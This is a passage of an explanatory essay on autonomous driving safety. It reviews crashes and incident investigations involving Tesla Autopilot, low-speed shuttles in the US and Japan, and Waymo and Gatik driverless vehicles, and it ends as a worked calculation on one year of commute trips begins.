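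When the car was in the middle of the gore, 375 feet from the attenuator, it was only about three metres to the left of where it should have been. Ordinary GPS can easily be wrong by that much, so the car would need to compare its surroundings with a detailed record of the road.

If the driver has had to correct the car even once to keep it in its lane, that route should be ruled out for unattended driving. A few good trips afterward should not be enough to restore it. Engineers would first need to find the cause, change the software and test it repeatedly at that spot, including with faded paint and low sun. The car should also not set off if it cannot determine its position accurately, and a route with lane markings it can't reliably detect is outside its operating conditions.

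Tesla left that last decision to the driver. It told drivers in an on-screen notice not to use Autopilot's steering where lane markings were "absent, faded, or ambiguous", but the car did not enforce this. Tesla told the NTSB that limits on operating conditions did not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use it. That reasoning does not cover an unattended car, which has no driver to decide.

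A supervised car could be less strict. It could prompt the driver to take over a mile before the gore and offer to resume afterwards, so Huang would have to drive manually for little more than a minute. The prompt has to come early because a driver absorbed in a game may need time to understand what is happening. If he ignored it, the car would need a safe alternative to continuing, such as taking an earlier exit.

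Under a strict rule, every correction would disable self-driving on that route, so the feature might seldom be available in a busy city. The rule could also give owners a reason to hide problems. Someone who wants to sleep on the way to work might hesitate to touch the wheel if doing so would cancel the feature for a month. The car should therefore log its own near misses, such as crossing a lane line without signalling, whether or not the driver reacts.

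A car learning a commute could also use records of other drivers' crashes. Drivers had damaged the attenuator at Mountain View at least 12 times since 2006, and it had needed more than twice as many repairs as any other left-exit attenuator in its district. A 2015 collision there was fatal. California had these records before Huang bought his Tesla, so a car learning his commute could have treated the gore as dangerous from the first day.

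## Low-speed shuttles on fixed routes: Las Vegas, Tokyo, Eiheiji and Hachioji

Low-speed shuttles are the closest existing equivalent to a car that drives a learned commute. Engineers survey a short route and fix the line the shuttle will follow, and the shuttle repeats it all day. It can drive only on a route prepared for it, unlike Autopilot, which had no record of the road Walter Huang drove to work. Shuttles are also slow, so their failures usually cause only minor damage and leave a data log that investigators can read.

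| Place and date | Route | Speed | Supervision | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, November 2017 | 0.6-mile downtown loop | Stationary when hit | Attendant aboard | Minor damage |
| Tokyo, August 2021 | Loop inside the Paralympic village | About 6 km/h | Operator aboard, Level 2 | One pedestrian slightly injured |
| Eiheiji, October 2023 | 2 km of a former railway line | About 4 km/h | No driver, Level 4, remote monitoring | No injuries |
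| Hachioji, August 2025 | Bus route between a station and a residential area | About 20 km/h, falling to 10 at impact | Driver aboard, Level 2 | Three people slightly injured |

The Eiheiji cart failed to recognise an object, the Las Vegas shuttle had no suitable response to another driver's behaviour, the Tokyo shuttle handed a decision to its operator at a bad moment, and the Hachioji bus had a software defect. More trips on the same route would have exposed some of these problems much sooner than others.

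### Eiheiji: simplifying the route

The route in Eiheiji, a town in Japan's Fukui Prefecture, is about as simple as a public route can be. It follows a disused railway line, now a path for pedestrians and cyclists, and ends near a large temple. AIST, a national research institute, converted Yamaha electric carts for the route, which AFP's *Japan's first fully autonomous vehicle suspended* compares to golf carts. Each cart follows the magnetic field of a wire laid along the path, so faded lane markings like those at Mountain View cannot lead it off course.

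In March 2021, Japan's transport ministry approved the carts for Level 3 driving under these operating conditions:

| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| Road | About 2 km of the path, with the guide wire and radio tags marking the course |
| Guidance | The cart must be on the wire and able to detect its magnetic field |
| Speed | 12 km/h at most |
| Weather and light | No night driving, no dense fog, and no rain or snow heavy enough to hide pedestrians from the sensors |
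| Surface | No ice or similar hazard |
| Traffic | No emergency vehicle on the path |

The path still crosses 12 town and farm roads. The ministry's outline of the first trial service, which began in December 2020, shows mirrors and retractable bollards at two points. Each cart had a lidar and a stereo camera to detect obstacles, and a bumper switch to stop it if it touched something. The service closed in January and February.

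The town and AIST reduced supervision in stages. According to the ministry's chronology, the first approval in 2020 allowed one remote driver to run two carts, and another later that year allowed three. During the trial service, a staff member also rode in the back seat. Under the Level 3 approval, the remote operator no longer had to watch continuously. On 30 March 2023, the ministry approved the carts for Level 4, with no driver on board or remote. The cart had to stop safely by itself if it had a fault or the weather suddenly changed. Level 4 service began on 21 May, after a separate operating permit was granted, according to *Automated Driving Mobility Services Configured with a Level 4 System Start* (2023), an announcement by Japan's industry ministry, METI. Staff still monitored the carts from a control room.

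At an industry ministry working group in December 2022, participants said that a service running under Eiheiji's very limited conditions would not prove enough for wider use. They also expected real operation to produce events that nobody had foreseen.

Ten months later, on 29 October 2023, a cart carrying four passengers at about walking pace touched the pedal of a parked bicycle, detected the contact and made an emergency stop. According to The Japan Times, the town's report found that the sensor unit had recognised the bicycle but the camera had not. The town suspended the service and planned to improve the cart's visual recognition and restart after the winter closure, which ran until the end of February 2024.

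The newspaper's summary does not explain how the cart combined the two results, but the sensor unit's detection was evidently not enough to stop it in time. Any vehicle with two kinds of sensor needs a rule for what to do when only one detects an obstacle. Braking every time would cause many false stops, but braking only when both detect something means that a blind spot in either one can cause a collision.

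The summary also gives no reason for the camera's failure. In a later briefing for organisers of automated bus services, the transport ministry listed inadequately trained image-recognition software among the causes of incidents in Japan, but did not link that cause to a named place. It advised organisers not to rely on such software alone when a vehicle must reliably detect a wide range of things.

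A parked bicycle on a cycle path is not unusual, but the cart could still make thousands of trips without a collision if the bicycles happened to stand clear of the wire. Engineers could have found the weakness sooner by comparing the two sensors after every trip and looking for objects that only one had recognised. They could have studied each disagreement as a near miss, even if the cart had passed the object safely. A record of earlier trips might also have helped, because a bicycle that was not there before should stand out in a comparison of the kind MODEST makes, even if the camera cannot identify it.

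### Las Vegas: stopping in the wrong place

The Las Vegas shuttle detected the hazard in plenty of time on 8 November 2017, its first day of carrying the public. It was a Navya Arma, a French electric vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals, and its operator, Keolis, had tested it for three weeks before the launch. The planners had chosen a route with only right turns to reduce conflicts with oncoming traffic. The shuttle could not leave its mapped path, even to go around a stopped car.

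According to the NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle, Las Vegas, Nevada* (2019), the shuttle detected a reversing delivery truck 45 metres away and began to slow at 30 metres. It stopped about three metres from the truck, as its engineers had programmed it to do for any obstacle. The truck kept reversing, and 11 seconds later its right front tyre hit the shuttle.

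During those 11 seconds, the attendant and passengers waved at the truck driver, and the attendant hit the window with his palm. To sound the horn or drive the shuttle manually, he needed a hand-held controller that was in a closed storage space. Just before the shuttle stopped, he had pressed an emergency button as a precaution, which switched off the motor and applied the brakes. He told investigators that he had considered moving the shuttle but had very little time, and that manual mode was not meant for emergencies.

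The truck driver had seen the shuttle coming. He assumed that it would stop at a "reasonable" distance, then turned his attention to a pedestrian in the alley behind him. The NTSB found that the probable cause was his reversing into the alley and expecting the shuttle to leave him enough room, and that the attendant's inability to take manual control in an emergency had contributed. Keolis had told federal regulators that trained staff would always be in a position to take control. After the crash, it required attendants to take the controller out at the start of each trip.

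On a street, unlike in a driveway, stopping may not be enough to avoid a collision. A commuting car with no attendant would need its own rules for sounding the horn and for reversing, and it would have to check that nobody is behind it before backing up.

More drives would probably have exposed this problem, because the truck driver used that delivery route two or three times a week and told investigators that reversing into the alley was normal procedure. A few more weeks of tests at delivery times might well have produced the same encounter. Someone would then have had to notice that stopping had not resolved the situation, because if the truck had stopped a metre away, the log would have recorded a successful stop for an obstacle.

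### Tokyo: the GO button at the crossing

The accident in the Tokyo Paralympic village involved a Toyota shuttle with a top speed of 19 km/h. The operator, a Toyota employee, stood at the controls and had to watch the surroundings at all times. The operator had a GO button, a SLOW DOWN button and an emergency stop, but could not steer or control the acceleration. Japan's Automated Vehicle Accident Investigation Committee (2023) reconstructed the accident from the vehicle's data and video.

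At a crossing, the shuttle's sensors searched the roadway and the nearby pavement, and the shuttle slowed or stopped if they detected anyone. The operator then checked the crossing and pressed GO, which removed the pavement from the search area so that a guard or bystander standing there could not keep the shuttle waiting indefinitely. The shuttle kept checking the part of the crossing in its own lane until it arrived, and it still braked for objects very close to its sides.

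On the afternoon of 26 August 2021, a shuttle turned right at a junction without traffic lights. A guard was managing the crossing, and a visually impaired athlete was walking towards it.

| Time before the shuttle stopped | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 s | The guard holds out an arm as a signal for pedestrians to wait |
| 9.1 s | The shuttle has almost stopped before the crossing, and the operator presses GO |
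| 5 s | The operator looks towards the athlete |
| 4 s | The shuttle starts to enter the crossing, and the athlete turns towards it |
| 2.2 s | The operator presses SLOW DOWN |
| 1.3 s | The sensors detect the athlete within 50 cm, and normal braking begins |
| 1.0 s | The athlete is within 30 cm, and emergency braking begins |
| 0 s | The shuttle stops after the athlete has walked into its left side |

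The athlete fell and suffered a minor injury to the left leg. The SLOW DOWN button took about 0.6 seconds to have any effect, because Toyota had made the braking gradual to keep passengers from falling. The operator pressed the emergency stop 0.85 seconds after the shuttle had stopped. This cut the power before the computer had saved its detailed sensor data, so investigators had to work without that data.

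The committee attributed the accident to several causes. It estimated that the operator had reacted roughly 0.8 to 1.2 seconds too late, possibly because he or she took the guard's outstretched arm to mean that the athlete would wait. The guard had seen the athlete but did not call out, and had not realised that the athlete could not see the signal. Toyota and the Games organisers understood that pedestrians had priority, but the security company had read "shuttle priority" in its manual and trained its guards to hold pedestrians back.

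Toyota had asked for traffic lights at every crossing, but the organisers cited cost and the lack of a power supply. Toyota also thought this junction needed six guards, but there were two. The committee recommended clearer agreement on traffic rules, signals that visually impaired people can use, better separation of vehicles and pedestrians, and more reliable data recording. When the service restarted on 31 August, it had more guards and a louder warning sound.

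This was partly a failure of interaction, since the system could not predict whether a person on the pavement would step out. The committee accepted that limit and considered it reasonable to leave the prediction to the operator, but this made the operator's judgement the main protection for anyone still on the pavement. Toyota warned in its instructions that the detection area at crossings was narrow and advised operators to slow down early. A design that continued to monitor the pavement after GO, and braked if somebody there turned towards the road, would not have depended on a single glance by the operator, though it would have been harder to build.

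The shuttles had run around the clock at intervals of 5 to 20 minutes since 7 July, apart from a short break between the two Games. The planned timetable implies that they passed through that junction roughly 3,400 to 13,700 times before the accident.

Fewer than a quarter of those passes took place after the Paralympic village opened on 15 August. Before then, few of the pedestrians would have been blind or partially sighted. This change in who was using an unchanged route is a distribution shift that no survey of the road could reveal. More passes might eventually have exposed the problem through a similar near miss, but asking who would be using the crossing would have been quicker and safer.

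### Handover between staff and machine

Other Japanese trials had simpler handover problems. In one case that the transport ministry reconstructed from a real incident, a driver took manual control to pass a parked vehicle and then tried to switch back to automated driving, but the conditions for switching were not met and the bus stayed in manual mode. The driver did not notice and did not steer, and the bus hit a roadside structure.

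In another, the driver took over only the steering to avoid a stopped vehicle on a hill, while the system kept control of the accelerator. Once the road ahead was clear, the bus downshifted and accelerated so sharply that a passenger fell and was hurt. In a third, a software function failed while the driver was controlling the pedals and the system was steering. The partial manual control prevented the automatic safe stop from working.

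Engineers can discover a confusing control during trips along a route only if staff misuse it on one of those trips. It is more efficient to test every combination of manual and automated control on a closed track and check that the driver can tell which one is active. A fully unattended commute would have no handovers on the road, but someone would still have to start the car correctly.

On 25 July 2020, an empty bus in an automated driving trial in Otsu scraped a kerb with its rear wheel on a left turn, according to the organisers' incident report. Video showed that it had been running about 45 centimetres to the left of its usual line before the bend. The organisers suspected that the driver had not centred the steering properly when starting automated mode. The driver had already made unusually many corrections on that trip, and should have reset the system or driven manually.

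A memory of the route could have been very useful here. A car that has recorded its normal line to within a few centimetres can detect that it is 45 centimetres off that line. It could then stop long before the kerb, without working out what had gone wrong.

### Hachioji: a target from 22 seconds earlier

On 29 August 2025, the seventh day of a planned nine-day trial in Hachioji, in western Tokyo, a bus left Takao station with 12 passengers and three staff. It was travelling at about 20 km/h under Level 2 automation when it suddenly turned left and hit a roadside tree at about 10 km/h. The impact damaged the windscreen and slightly injured three people. The organisers cancelled the rest of the trial.

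The Tokyo Metropolitan Government's technical account attributes the swerve to a defect in how the control software handled target positions. The software was supposed to read a new target position and direction every tenth of a second, but an old target had remained in memory, and the software read it 22 seconds later. The bus then steered sharply to return to a place it had already left.

Two other weaknesses let the error become a crash. At around 30 km/h, the system blocked sudden steering that could make the bus skid or roll over, but at around 20 km/h it did not, so the software could turn the front wheels about 25 degrees to the left. The software also planned its next path without accounting for the wheels' angle. There was no tree on that path, so the collision-avoidance function did not activate. The bus could not follow the path with its wheels turned so far, and it had no independent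 system to check where it was heading.

Each of these three faults has a proposed fix. Engineers would timestamp each piece of control data so that the software could reject old targets. They would also limit how far and how fast the system could turn the steering, and add a separate collision-avoidance system.

The defect had been there since development, so every earlier trip with that software carried the same risk. The bus model had already received Level 4 approval, though it is unclear from the account whether the approved vehicles ran the same software. A clean record on the route would have shown only that the old data had not yet caused a swerve. More trips might eventually have exposed the defect, but probably by causing this kind of accident.

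Engineers reproduced the fault in simulation after the crash. Before the crash, they could have tested how the bus responded when its data arrived late, stopped arriving or came from the wrong moment. These tests don't require a particular road. The defect was also unrelated to how well the bus knew its route, so a car that had learned its owner's commute perfectly could have a similar one.

### Komatsu: two contacts at one station

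The service in Komatsu, a city on Japan's west coast, has been running for much longer. Its buses have operated between the railway station and the airport as a paid Level 2 service since March 2024, and carry more than 20,000 people a year. The city's March 2026 newsletter reports that about 7.5 kilometres of the route had Level 4 approval, and that the city was replacing its two buses with a newer model.

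On 13 May 2026, an empty bus touched a kerb in the rotary outside the station. The city first reported that the steering had responded late. In July, after further analysis, it said the steering had turned less than the software instructed, so the bus took the bend too wide. Investigators found no fault in the driving software or in the parts used for manual steering, and concluded that the fault lay in the steering equipment used only in automated mode. They could not reproduce it at the depot or during three days of tests at the rotary.

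The city replaced that equipment and added two safeguards. One stopped the bus if its steering angle differed too much from the instructed angle, and the other controlled or stopped the bus if it started to leave its planned path. Test drives went well, and automated service restarted on 4 August.

Two weeks later, on 18 August, a bus with 11 passengers scraped a kerb near the entrance to the same rotary. Nobody was hurt. The city suspended automated driving again and said that day that it did not know whether the two incidents were connected. At a press conference three days later, the mayor described the damage as scratches to the bus and the kerb.

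Komatsu had done much of what a cautious owner would want after the corrections at Mountain View. If the August contact had the same cause, three days of tests and the new safeguards were not enough to catch it. Otherwise, there was still another way for the bus to hit a kerb at one station after more than two years of service.

Repeating a route helps detect equipment faults if the vehicle records small differences between the software's commands and the wheels' movements. A difference that grows from trip to trip could reveal a fault before the vehicle hits a kerb. An intermittent fault may give no such warning, and a newly fitted part has no earlier trips for comparison.

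### What repeated trips revealed, and how much harm low speed prevented

A trial in Kumamoto shows how driving a route repeatedly can reveal problems particular to it. In October and November 2025, a Level 2 bus made 179 trips in 30 days. According to the city's summary, the bus could not always get around parked vehicles, did not correctly detect the space occupied by a truck parked with its load bed open, and sometimes could not finish a right turn before the lights changed.

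But the problems persisted after they were identified. The bus drove itself for 85.1% of the distance or time that the city counted, compared with 86.8% in the previous trial. The figure was 90.7% excluding trips that staff had to drive manually throughout because of a system fault. The city planned to consider changing part of the route and using a different vehicle, both of which would make some of the earlier experience less relevant.

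The transport ministry counted one incident related to automated driving functions in 2022, two in 2023 and five in 2024. It attributed the rise to the growing number of trials. In 2024 it also counted 14 cases unrelated to those functions, four of which were vehicle faults. The figures cover only cases known to the authorities, and we can't calculate an accident rate from them without the distance driven. The cases are more useful as examples of what can go wrong.

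Low speed kept most of the harm small. The cart at Eiheiji touched a pedal at 4 km/h, and the shuttle in Tokyo had slowed from about 6 km/h when it stopped beside the athlete. A car at 60 mph has about 65 times as much kinetic energy as the same car at 12 km/h, and far less time to recover from a bad steering command. Low speed did less to protect the passenger who fell during the sudden acceleration, and at Hachioji the steering limit did not apply at low speed.

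Our commuter could copy some of Eiheiji's precautions, such as not traveling at night or on ice, but could not lay a guide wire along the highway or close it to other drivers. At Eiheiji's speed limit, the ten-mile commute would take about 80 minutes.

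## Driverless taxis and trucks on well-known roads: Waymo and Gatik

Waymo's taxis and Gatik's delivery trucks drive at normal speeds in normal traffic with nobody at the wheel, on roads their operators know well. They are the strongest evidence so far that unattended driving can be safe when a company limits where its vehicles go. Waymo has a much larger driving record, but Gatik's trucks are more like a commuter's car because they travel back and forth between the same few places.

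### Gatik's short delivery routes

In 2021, Gatik ran a truck with nobody behind the wheel on a short delivery route for Walmart in Bentonville, Arkansas. The company had chosen to carry goods between warehouses, distribution centres and shops, on routes that hardly change, which makes the driving easier. Fortune (2022) describes a later contract to supply Sam's Club stores using 26-foot box trucks, which are much smaller than the tractor-trailers that usually do this work. The fixed routes also made commercial sense, because small trucks on short urban routes can make more frequent trips. Gatik expected deliveries to increase from one or two days a week to between two and four.

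The Bentonville run left the safety question open, even for Gatik. In October 2024, the company promised not to launch driverless operations until two independent reviewers, Edge Case Research and the German testing company TÜV SÜD, had examined its system, according to Transport Topics' *Gatik AI Partners With Experts for Autonomous Safety Audit*. FreightWaves' *Gatik launches fully driverless commercial trucking operations* reports that state agencies in Texas, Arizona and Arkansas also carried out reviews, that Gatik trained first responders, and that its trucks have redundant safety-critical systems.

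Gatik's head of safety innovation said the company would not operate until its safety case was closed, according to Hoodline's *Robot Rigs Roll Through North Texas as Driverless Tests Hit High Gear* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Closing it presumably means that every claim in the argument has evidence to support it.

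Gatik (2026) announced in January that its trucks had completed 60,000 orders "without incident" since mid-2025, with no driver or observer at the wheel. Each order can't have been a separate trip, because Transportation Today's *Gatik becomes first U.S. company to use fully driverless trucks* gives the company's driverless total as just over 10,000 miles on public roads, which would average a sixth of a mile per trip.

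Ten thousand miles is two years of driving on our imagined commute. At the human crash rate Waymo uses for its own cities, an average driver would have about a 96% chance of driving that far without an injury crash. Gatik's clean record is therefore weak evidence of safety, though it shows that the trucks can do the job. The company had about 10 driverless trucks in April 2026 and planned to have roughly 60, according to Hoodline. On one route that Gatik publicised in June, its trucks carry snacks about four miles from a distribution centre to a Walmart.

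Outsiders have reviewed Gatik's engineering and safety argument, but they can't check its crash rate as they can Waymo's. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, notes in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that companies do not have to report their mileage and that only Waymo provides its driverless mileage voluntarily.

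### Waymo's crash record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, including 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Waymo's total for the first four areas was 170.7 million at the end of 2025. Its cars there added about 92 million miles in the next six months, or half a million a day, a distance that would take our commuter a century at 5,000 miles a year.

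Waymo compares its crash rate with that of human drivers as follows:

1. It counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. It leaves out cases in which nothing touched the Waymo car or the car was properly parked.
2. It calculates a human rate from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, using only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways.
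3. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.
4. For injury crashes, it raises the human rate, because an estimated 32% of them never reach police records.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
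| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The intervals in the last column are calculated from Waymo's crash counts with the Poisson method Waymo uses for its crash rates. The calculation treats the human rate as exact. The first interval is the widest because it is based on only three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers.

These intervals account only for chance, not for errors in the human crash rate. Without the correction for unreported crashes, for example, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

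The improvement is greatest at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had about 404. It is smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with 169. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in most of the more serious ones, another driver probably hit the automated car. Jang (2026) studied federal crash reports from all operators for 2021 to 2024 in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, and found that in rear-end crashes above a set level of severity, driverless vehicles struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them.

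### Objections to the comparison

Waymo produced these figures itself, though its method has passed peer review, including in Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). IIHS independently tested Waymo's safety over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers. That estimate rests on 64 crashes, so chance alone gives it an uncertainty range of roughly 59% to 75%.

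The result varied widely by city. IIHS found a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures are compatible, because IIHS also counted crashes that only damaged property and covered an earlier period, but they show how much the result depends on what counts as a crash.

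Another criticism is that an empty taxi has nobody inside to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless vehicles in the crash reports were unoccupied. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless vehicles injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only occupied driverless vehicles, the 28% rose to 44%, so empty vehicles explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its reduction in airbag deployments is about as large as its reduction in injuries, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. That is a good answer for crash rates, but the airbag figure is still the more relevant one for a commuter who plans to sit in the car.

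The human average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo says it cannot calculate a comparable rate for attentive, sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. A careful commuter on quiet suburban roads may be much safer than the average driver in San Francisco.

The comparison does not yet cover freeways, or fatal crashes as a separate category, because Waymo has too few miles for either. It also combines many versions of the software, so the average could hide a fault introduced by one update. Despite these reservations, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on these cities' streets. The comparison provides much less evidence about rare events in which the car behaves badly but hits nothing. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that found disruptions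 to emergency services and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark on streets where Waymo's cars drove every day. The cars were designed to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car also sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it could proceed, and waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment.

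Waymo and the city later gave the California Public Utilities Commission separate accounts, which together give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first signals fail, and Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them for several hours |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arrive at the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and remote staff take longer to answer |
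| 5:14 p.m. | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stalled Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service and speeds up efforts to park its cars or return them to the depot |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | Reports of problems to the city reach their peak |

Waymo (2026) said that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the state's definition of needing outside help. The cars drove on from more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo noted that some of the stops were ordinary traffic delays. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reported that people retrieved cars at least 63 times.

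In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the agency identified 42 reported incidents with driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, most of it on hold. The agency thinks its records greatly understate the disruption because its staff were busy dealing with the emergency.

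Waymo said at a hearing in March 2026 that about 70 remote workers were on duty for its whole fleet at any given time, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*. With more than 2,500 cars, that is one worker for about 36 cars. That may be enough when cars need help one at a time, but a power cut can lead to hundreds of requests within the same hour. CBS News also reports that cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed, whereas Waymo's filing attributes the stalls to the number of requests. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that some of the stalled cars then blocked others.

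Waymo has since added an automatic alert for sudden increases in requests for help with dark traffic signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman argued that regulators should require proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, called for backup remote operations.

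The cars could generally cross a junction whose traffic lights were out. The weak point was a safety check that relied on a small group of people. Normal trips through those junctions, however many, would not have tested how many requests that group could handle at once. Waymo could have found the limit sooner by simulating hundreds of simultaneous requests.

### School buses in Austin

A software update caused the school-bus failures. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. An update dated 20 August 2025, which reached much of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software could then treat a car waiting for a stopped school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing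 or its stop arm out.

In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a stopped school bus. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. NHTSA opened its own investigation on 17 October, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists media reports as the trigger. Waymo decided on 30 October to release a fix outside its normal schedule, and it updated the fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault but no collisions.

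The Austin school district objected that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended". In a letter quoted by Government Technology, the district described a car that passed a bus just after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, after the recall, another Waymo car met a school bus picking up students in Austin. This time the car stopped and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, notes that five other vehicles passed the bus.

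Knowing the route might have helped in January. A school bus usually stops at the same places at about the same times, so a commuter's car could learn where and when to expect one and treat a remote worker's "No" as doubtful. Knowing the route would not have prevented the September fault, because the car had already detected the bus and then chose the wrong action.

A commuter's car could pass the same bus stop without trouble all spring and then behave differently after an update. The earlier trips would be little evidence of how the new version behaves, so the carmaker would have to repeat its tests with school buses before every update that could affect how the car behaves near them.

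### Floods and closed lanes in 2026

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but kept going. That day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and states that Waymo was still developing a permanent fix in May. In November, several Waymo cars stalled in traffic after heavy rain in San Francisco, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

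The dip under the railway bridge on our imagined commute could flood in the same way. A car restricted to that route could refuse to set off after heavy rain, which would be much easier than judging the depth of the water on arrival. It would still need to stop safely if a burst pipe flooded the dip on a dry day.

On 11 and 19 April, Waymo's cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps in Phoenix and entered planned construction zones, six times in all. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the behaviour to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

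After the May events, Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. The failures in two regions a month apart suggest that a car needs to respond properly to the cones in front of it, even when it has better information about planned closures.

On 4 July, holiday gridlock in San Francisco kept some Waymo cars idling until their batteries ran out, and they then blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). A commuter's car could avoid this fairly easily by keeping enough charge for a long delay and parking before the battery got too low.

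Waymo responded to the flood and the roadworks by first limiting the conditions in which its cars could drive, then working on the software. Restricting where a car may drive is therefore also a quick way to deal with a newly discovered fault, but only if someone notices the fault and can restrict every affected car.

### What a carmaker could provide

A personal car could get much of what these operators have from its maker, but not from its owner's trips.

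| What the operators have | Could a carmaker provide it? |
|---|---|
| Driving experience from many places | Yes, as part of the software |
| Simulation of rare events | Yes, though the maker would also need an accurate model of the owner's route |
| Redundant hardware | Yes, but it would have to be in the car from the start |
| Remote staff | Yes, as a paid service, with enough staff for a regional emergency |
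| A fleet that reports new events | Yes, if enough owners have the same system and share their data |
| Central control over updates and use | Partly, because the owner keeps the car and may miss or delay an update |

An unattended car needs redundant hardware because no one can take over when something breaks. *From Closed Course to Public Roads*, by Waabi, another driverless-truck company, explains that the person in a supervised truck watches for faults and stops the truck safely if necessary. A driverless truck needs a system to do this. A carmaker could install backup brakes, steering and computers at the factory, but a software update could not add them to a car sold without them.

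The last row of the table could be the hardest to match. Waymo owns every vehicle in these recalls, so it could restrict the whole fleet on the day a car encountered the flood, but Tesla's update never reached Walter Huang's car. A carmaker could address this by blocking unattended driving until the car had confirmed with the maker that its software was up to date and its route was still approved.

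A fleet would also let the maker learn about rare events that one car might not encounter for years. The first driver to encounter a new kind of roadworks would trigger a report, and the maker could then restrict or update the other cars. But as with Li Auto's shared memory of junctions, an equipped car would still have to encounter each change first.

### Trained on one route or restricted to it

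Waymo and Gatik restrict where their vehicles drive, but neither operator's vehicles learned to drive from a single route. Waymo combines experience from several cities with simulation, and its cars check their sensor data against maps loaded in advance, as Jacobs describes in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. Gatik uses its driving system in Texas, Arizona and Arkansas, though each truck keeps to approved routes.

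The owner's drives would still give a restricted car what redpoint5 calls a "jumpstart". They could supply or update its map, record where the school bus usually stops, and show which parts of the route need more testing.

Waymo's record does not show how much of its safety comes from the restrictions and how much from the cars' general ability, because all its driverless miles were driven with both. Its restrictions also cover whole service areas rather than single routes, so its cars can often go around a blocked street. If the dip under the railway bridge flooded, a car approved for only one ten-mile route would have to stay at home, or stop safely and wait for someone to drive it.

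## How much one commute can prove: a worked calculation

Suppose the car drives the ten-mile commute for a year and nothing goes wrong. Excluding holidays and sick days, the commuter goes to work on 230 days, so the car makes 460 trips and covers 4,600 miles. This is weak evidence that the car could drive the route safely without a person, even though it is a lot of practice on one road.

### What 460 clean trips rule out

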